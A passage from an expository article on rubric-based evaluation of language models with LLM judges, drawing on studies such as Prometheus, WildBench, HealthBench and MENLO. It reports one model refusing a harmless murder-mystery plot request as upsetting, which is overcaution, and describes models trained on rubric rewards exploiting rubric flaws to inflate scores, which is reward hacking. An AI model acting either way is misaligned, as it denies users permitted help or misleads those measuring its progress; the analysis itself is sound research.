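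The skill scores again showed larger gaps in substance than in style. Vicuna-13B and WizardLM-13B, both tuned on answers from GPT-3.5, almost matched GPT-3.5 on readability and conciseness but fell well short on logic and background knowledge. Human graders also found that Vicuna and Alpaca had their largest gaps in those two areas. Increasing the size of another tuned LLaMA from 7 to 65 billion parameters improved its logical skills quickly but its readability only slowly.

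Ye and colleagues also tested whether finer criteria make a judge less swayed by padding. They had GPT-3.5 write wordier versions of its answers to the 89 hardest items, keeping the content, and counted how often GPT-4's score stayed the same. Scores stayed the same least often when GPT-4 gave a single overall score, and most often when it used criteria written for the particular question. They used question-specific criteria only on those 89 items because someone has to check each list by hand.

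### Criteria for one request

A fixed list of skills can't cover everything users care about, such as whether a text suits a child. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained a judge to apply whatever rubric the user supplies. They wrote 50 rubrics and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000. GPT-4 also wrote 20 requests for each rubric and five answers to each request, one meant to earn each grade from 1 to 5. The researchers kept the lengths similar across grades so that the judge wouldn't learn to reward longer answers. They then tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the 100,000 graded answers.

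On 45 rubrics, Prometheus's scores correlated with crowd workers' scores at 0.897, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5. The lead over GPT-4 is too small to mean anything with so few rubrics. Some of the test answers were also written to deserve a particular grade, which makes good and bad answers easier to tell apart than in ordinary use. Still, Prometheus is itself an imitation model, and it did well at the one task its training data covered heavily, as the Berkeley group would have predicted.

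Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) built *WildBench* from 1,024 difficult requests, selected from over a million logged chatbot conversations, and gave each request its own checklist. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted five to ten questions for each checklist, and people reviewed them. One user asked for a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the economic impact of the G20 summit, with plenty of data and some ancient Indian references. The checklist for this request includes questions about the essay's length, poetic language and Indian references. To grade a response, GPT-4 Turbo works through the questions, lists strengths and weaknesses, and gives a score from 1 to 10.

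WildBench reversed one odd result from AlpacaEval. On AlpacaEval, a version of Llama 3 8B with extra preference training had a length-controlled win rate of 44.7%, compared with 34.4% for the much larger Llama 3 70B. On WildBench's individual scores, the larger model led by 60.4 to 53.9. Lin and colleagues attributed the AlpacaEval result to that benchmark's easy, repetitive requests and its prompt for the judge, so WildBench's checklists may not fully explain the reversal.

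They compared their scores with Chatbot Arena's ratings on harder English prompts. In their ablation, the correlation was 0.925 with the checklists and 0.905 without them. The gain is small, and like AlpacaEval's correlation with the Arena, it reflects agreement with users' votes rather than accuracy.

### Criteria written by physicians

According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. GPT-4.1 checks whether an answer meets each criterion.

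*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes the data OpenAI used to check this grader, in which 186 of the physicians judged whether answers met 34 widely shared criteria. GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709. F1 measures how well a grader finds the cases with a given label without mislabeling others, and macro-F1 averages it over "met" and "not met". A grader that always chose "met" would match the physicians' judgments 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44. Agreement between GPT-4.1 and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as between physicians.

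The physicians split on 22.5% of cases, even though each only had to say yes or no to a written statement. Differences in how strict they were explained very little of the variation in their verdicts. Better-worded criteria wouldn't help much either, because the choice of criterion explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. But missing context explained only about 3% of the variation, and most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

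The grading is easy to repeat. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied 41,180 HealthBench criteria to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. On a sample of the physicians' verdicts, the same GPT-4.1 grader scored 0.707, almost exactly the original figure.

Critics have objected more to the point values. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes people for setting them by hand without explaining why one item matters more than another, and proposes deriving criteria from clinical guidelines instead. An average over thousands of conversations can also hide dangerous failures. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but their worst-case scores were still about a third below their averages. *ClinConsensus* partly addresses thin answers by giving no credit to a response that meets fewer than 10 of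 its 30 criteria.

### Clinicians who voted and scored

HealthBench doesn't show whether physicians would have preferred the answers that met their criteria. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 26,804 blind comparisons of answers from 13 models, made by more than 736 clinicians in at least 28 countries. The same clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −1 or −2 meant a clinically meaningful failure.

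The most preferred model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings. Elhassan and colleagues contrast it with a "more conservative" model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which failed in 7.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second in the preference ranking, so this comparison is weak evidence that clinicians dislike safe answers.

They report a negative association between preference and safety, with a correlation of −0.61 in a chart of preference rank against harmlessness failures. Their own table doesn't support this. Across the twelve models it lists, preference score has a correlation of about −0.06 with harmlessness failure rate and about 0.12 with average accuracy. On these figures, a model's popularity was almost unrelated to its safety. Even that is uncertain, because the models faced different cases. Only some had to read images of heart tracings, on which nearly 90% of answers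 failed.

The individual votes are better evidence because each one compares two answers to the same case. In 5,168 comparisons, the researchers could check a clinician's vote against the scores that the same clinician gave.

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Same score | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54% | 42% | 4% |
| Accuracy | 61% | 37% | 2% |

When a clinician thought one answer was safer, the vote went to that answer about 93% of the time, and when a clinician thought one was more accurate, about 97%. The study's title therefore overstates its findings, at least for individual votes. Elhassan and colleagues emphasize that in 46% of votes the chosen answer was no safer than the other, but most of those were ties on safety, so the voter had to decide on other grounds.

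The close match could also make the voters' judgment look better than it was. Someone who has just picked an answer may score it higher on every criterion, as Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers seemed to do, and nobody independently checked the scores.

Winning answers tended to be longer. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the votes slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did (a pseudo-R² of 0.59 against 0.55, where 0 means no predictive value). The researchers call the first group "surface" features, but that label doesn't fit completeness, because a medical answer that leaves out a warning sign can be dangerous. The two groups of features also overlapped heavily.

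Among short answers, the models that clinicians preferred also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.62. The most worrying result is that the correlation was only 0.01 among long answers, where about half of the ratings recorded an accuracy failure, compared with a quarter for short ones. Long answers may go with harder cases, but busy doctors, like anyone else, may well find it harder to compare two long answers for errors.

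### Two answers in view

Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) found in *MENLO* that language models are bad at scoring answers one at a time, which might otherwise seem the obvious fix if votes mix accuracy with everything else. Their dataset has 6,423 pairs of answers in 47 language varieties. Native speakers graded the answers from 1 to 5 on fluency, tone, local tone or local factuality, and they agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.84).

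The researchers then asked language models for the same grades, with and without the written rubric, showing them either one answer or both. The table gives macro-F1, this time averaged over the five grades and multiplied by 100.

| Judge | One answer, no rubric | One answer, rubric | Two answers, no rubric | Two answers, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16.0 | 23.1 | 32.7 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4o | 22.5 | 26.0 | 36.7 | 37.6 |
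| GPT-4.1 | 22.3 | 32.2 | 37.4 | 38.5 |
| o3 | 25.4 | 26.5 | 35.6 | 35.4 |

When the judge had the rubric, seeing a second answer raised the score by up to 12.4 points (for Qwen3-4B) and helped more than three graded examples did. The rubric added 4.3 points on average when the judge saw one answer, but only about one point when it saw two. A second answer apparently gives the judge something to compare against, which is also part of a rubric's purpose.

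This doesn't support going back to votes, because the judges graded each answer against the criteria instead of saying which they preferred, and the researchers worked out the preference from the grades. The human graders had also seen both answers at once, so a judge that did the same had a better chance of matching them. Every score in the table is low, so even the best of these setups often failed to match the human grade.

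Other designs combine criteria and comparison in different ways:

- WildBench has a pairwise version in which the judge goes through the checklist for both answers before choosing. A model earns 1 point for a much better answer and half a point for a slightly better one, and loses the same amounts for worse ones. If the winner is only slightly better but more than a set number of characters longer, the result becomes a tie. A margin of 500 characters matched Arena ratings best.
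- *Prometheus 2* (2024) merges a judge trained to score single answers with one trained to compare pairs, so the same model can do either with a custom criterion.
- Elhassan and colleagues let the criteria overrule the vote. If a clinician preferred one answer but scored the other higher on harmlessness or accuracy, they reversed the vote and recalculated the ranking.

Under the third rule, a vote for Assistant A, which gave 450 grams of flour, would count for B if the voter had noticed that 450 was wrong. The rule corrects for voters who knowingly choose polish over accuracy, but not for errors that voters miss.

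### How a rubric can mislead

A rubric can itself be biased. LIMA's six-point scale gave its top grade only to answers with headings or lists. Less obviously, criteria that reward an answer for mentioning something favor longer answers, which have more chances to mention it. About 70% of the criteria in *Does the Citation Matter?* describe content to include, and only 30% describe content to avoid. That may be why, in the study of medical judges described earlier, doubling an answer's length also raised its score on a list of criteria.

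Rubrics also don't measure anything their writers leave out. The G20 checklist includes a question about whether the essay contains "a significant amount of factual and empirical data". None of the six questions printed in the paper covers whether the data are correct, so an essay full of invented statistics could satisfy all of them. The judge might still mark it down, but that would be because of the general scoring instructions, which mention factual errors, rather than the checklist.

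A grader's overall impression of a reply can also affect its scores on separate criteria, which psychologists call a halo effect. The URIAL study includes what looks like a clear example. A user asked for a creative twist for a murder mystery. Llama 2 70B-Chat refused, on the grounds that murder mysteries might upset people, while the URIAL version offered ten ideas. GPT-4 noted that neither reply contained factual information, yet gave the refusal 3 for factuality and the list of ideas 5. GPT-4 seems to have rated the list higher on factuality because it found it more helpful.

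GPT-4 could also score the criteria separately. When a tuned Mistral model said that Facebook's parent company had never changed its name, GPT-4 gave the answer 5 for clarity and 1 for factuality. A clear, checkable error is probably easier to confine to one score than a vague sense that an answer is good.

The halo effect may have inflated the main URIAL result. Replacing plain examples with stylish ones and adding instructions raised Llama 2 7B's factuality score from 3.56 to 4.16 without changing the model's weights. The new prompt may have drawn out knowledge the model already had, or GPT-4 may have given better-looking answers more credit for accuracy. It is hard to tell which without reference answers. If GPT-4 scored the answers too high, the true gap in factuality between this model and GPT-4 would be wider than the measured 0.74 points.

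GPT-4 graded all five aspects in one reply there, so each grade could influence the next. *Does the Citation Matter?* sent each criterion to the grader in a separate request. This stops one score from affecting another, but the grader still reads the whole answer each time, so the answer's general appeal can still raise each score.

### Training a model to satisfy a rubric

Developers also use a judge's rubric scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. This extends the method beyond math and code, where a program can check the result, but the model can also learn to exploit any flaw in the rubric. With the first set of points for the flour question, a model could earn 4 of the 7 points on every recipe request without doing any arithmetic.

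Whitehouse and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B to judge how native answers sounded, then used it to train another copy to write native-sounding answers. Human raters agreed that the answers improved, so the model had learned something real from the reward. But the improvement was 0.6 points larger in language-model judges' scores than in human ratings. Some of what the model learned evidently raised the judges' scores more than native speakers' ratings, and anyone who tracked progress with such judges alone would have overestimated it.

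Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, found a related problem in models that predict what people like: the more weight a model gave to written criteria, the less it captured of the preferences those criteria left out. Giving more weight to those other preferences did not have the opposite effect. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim for it.

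### Preferences that people can't put into words

Spangher and colleagues mainly aimed to measure how much of a preference can be captured by criteria. They gathered 317 million human judgments of 2.8 million texts, including upvotes for short stories, acceptances of research papers and projects' decisions to adopt code. They built three kinds of model to predict the judgments. The first could use only computer programs, which can count words or run code. The second added written criteria scored by a language model, such as "no stumbles read aloud". The third learned directly from the texts and judgments, without needing any stated criteria.

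For upvotes on one story-writing forum, the second model had an AUC of 0.665 and the third 0.792. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a text people favored above one they didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The criteria therefore captured

$$\frac{0.665 - 0.5}{0.792 - 0.5} \approx 57\%$$

of what the third model could predict. Across fields, the researchers put the share at 85% or more for code, math, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% for humor, fiction and academic peer review, although some coding and math tasks fell below 75%. Experts' selections were easier to capture than votes by a large community.

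The gap remained after the researchers used four automatic methods to search for more criteria, estimated the value of those still missing, and tried better prompts and stronger judges. This suggests that they had not simply missed the right criteria. They also tried to remove irrelevant clues such as the time of posting. Two people who read texts that only the third model had rated highly often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. Readers can recognize a good twist, but it is hard to write a criterion that a judge could use to identify one.

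All of this concerns texts people wrote for each other, and a chatbot's answer about mortgage rates probably depends less on these things. A rubric that captures 85% of a preference also isn't necessarily worse for missing the other 15%. If voters like an answer partly for its confident tone, leaving that out improves the rubric.

Results from a mathematics forum show that preferences can be a poor test of correctness, even among people who care about it. Programs that tried to check formulas and proofs barely predicted which answer the asker would accept, with an AUC of 0.55 at most. The best written criteria, including "brief, inevitable, clear argument", reached 0.65 or 0.66. The programs may have been poor at spotting errors, or most answers may have been correct, leaving the asker to choose the one that explained the result best.
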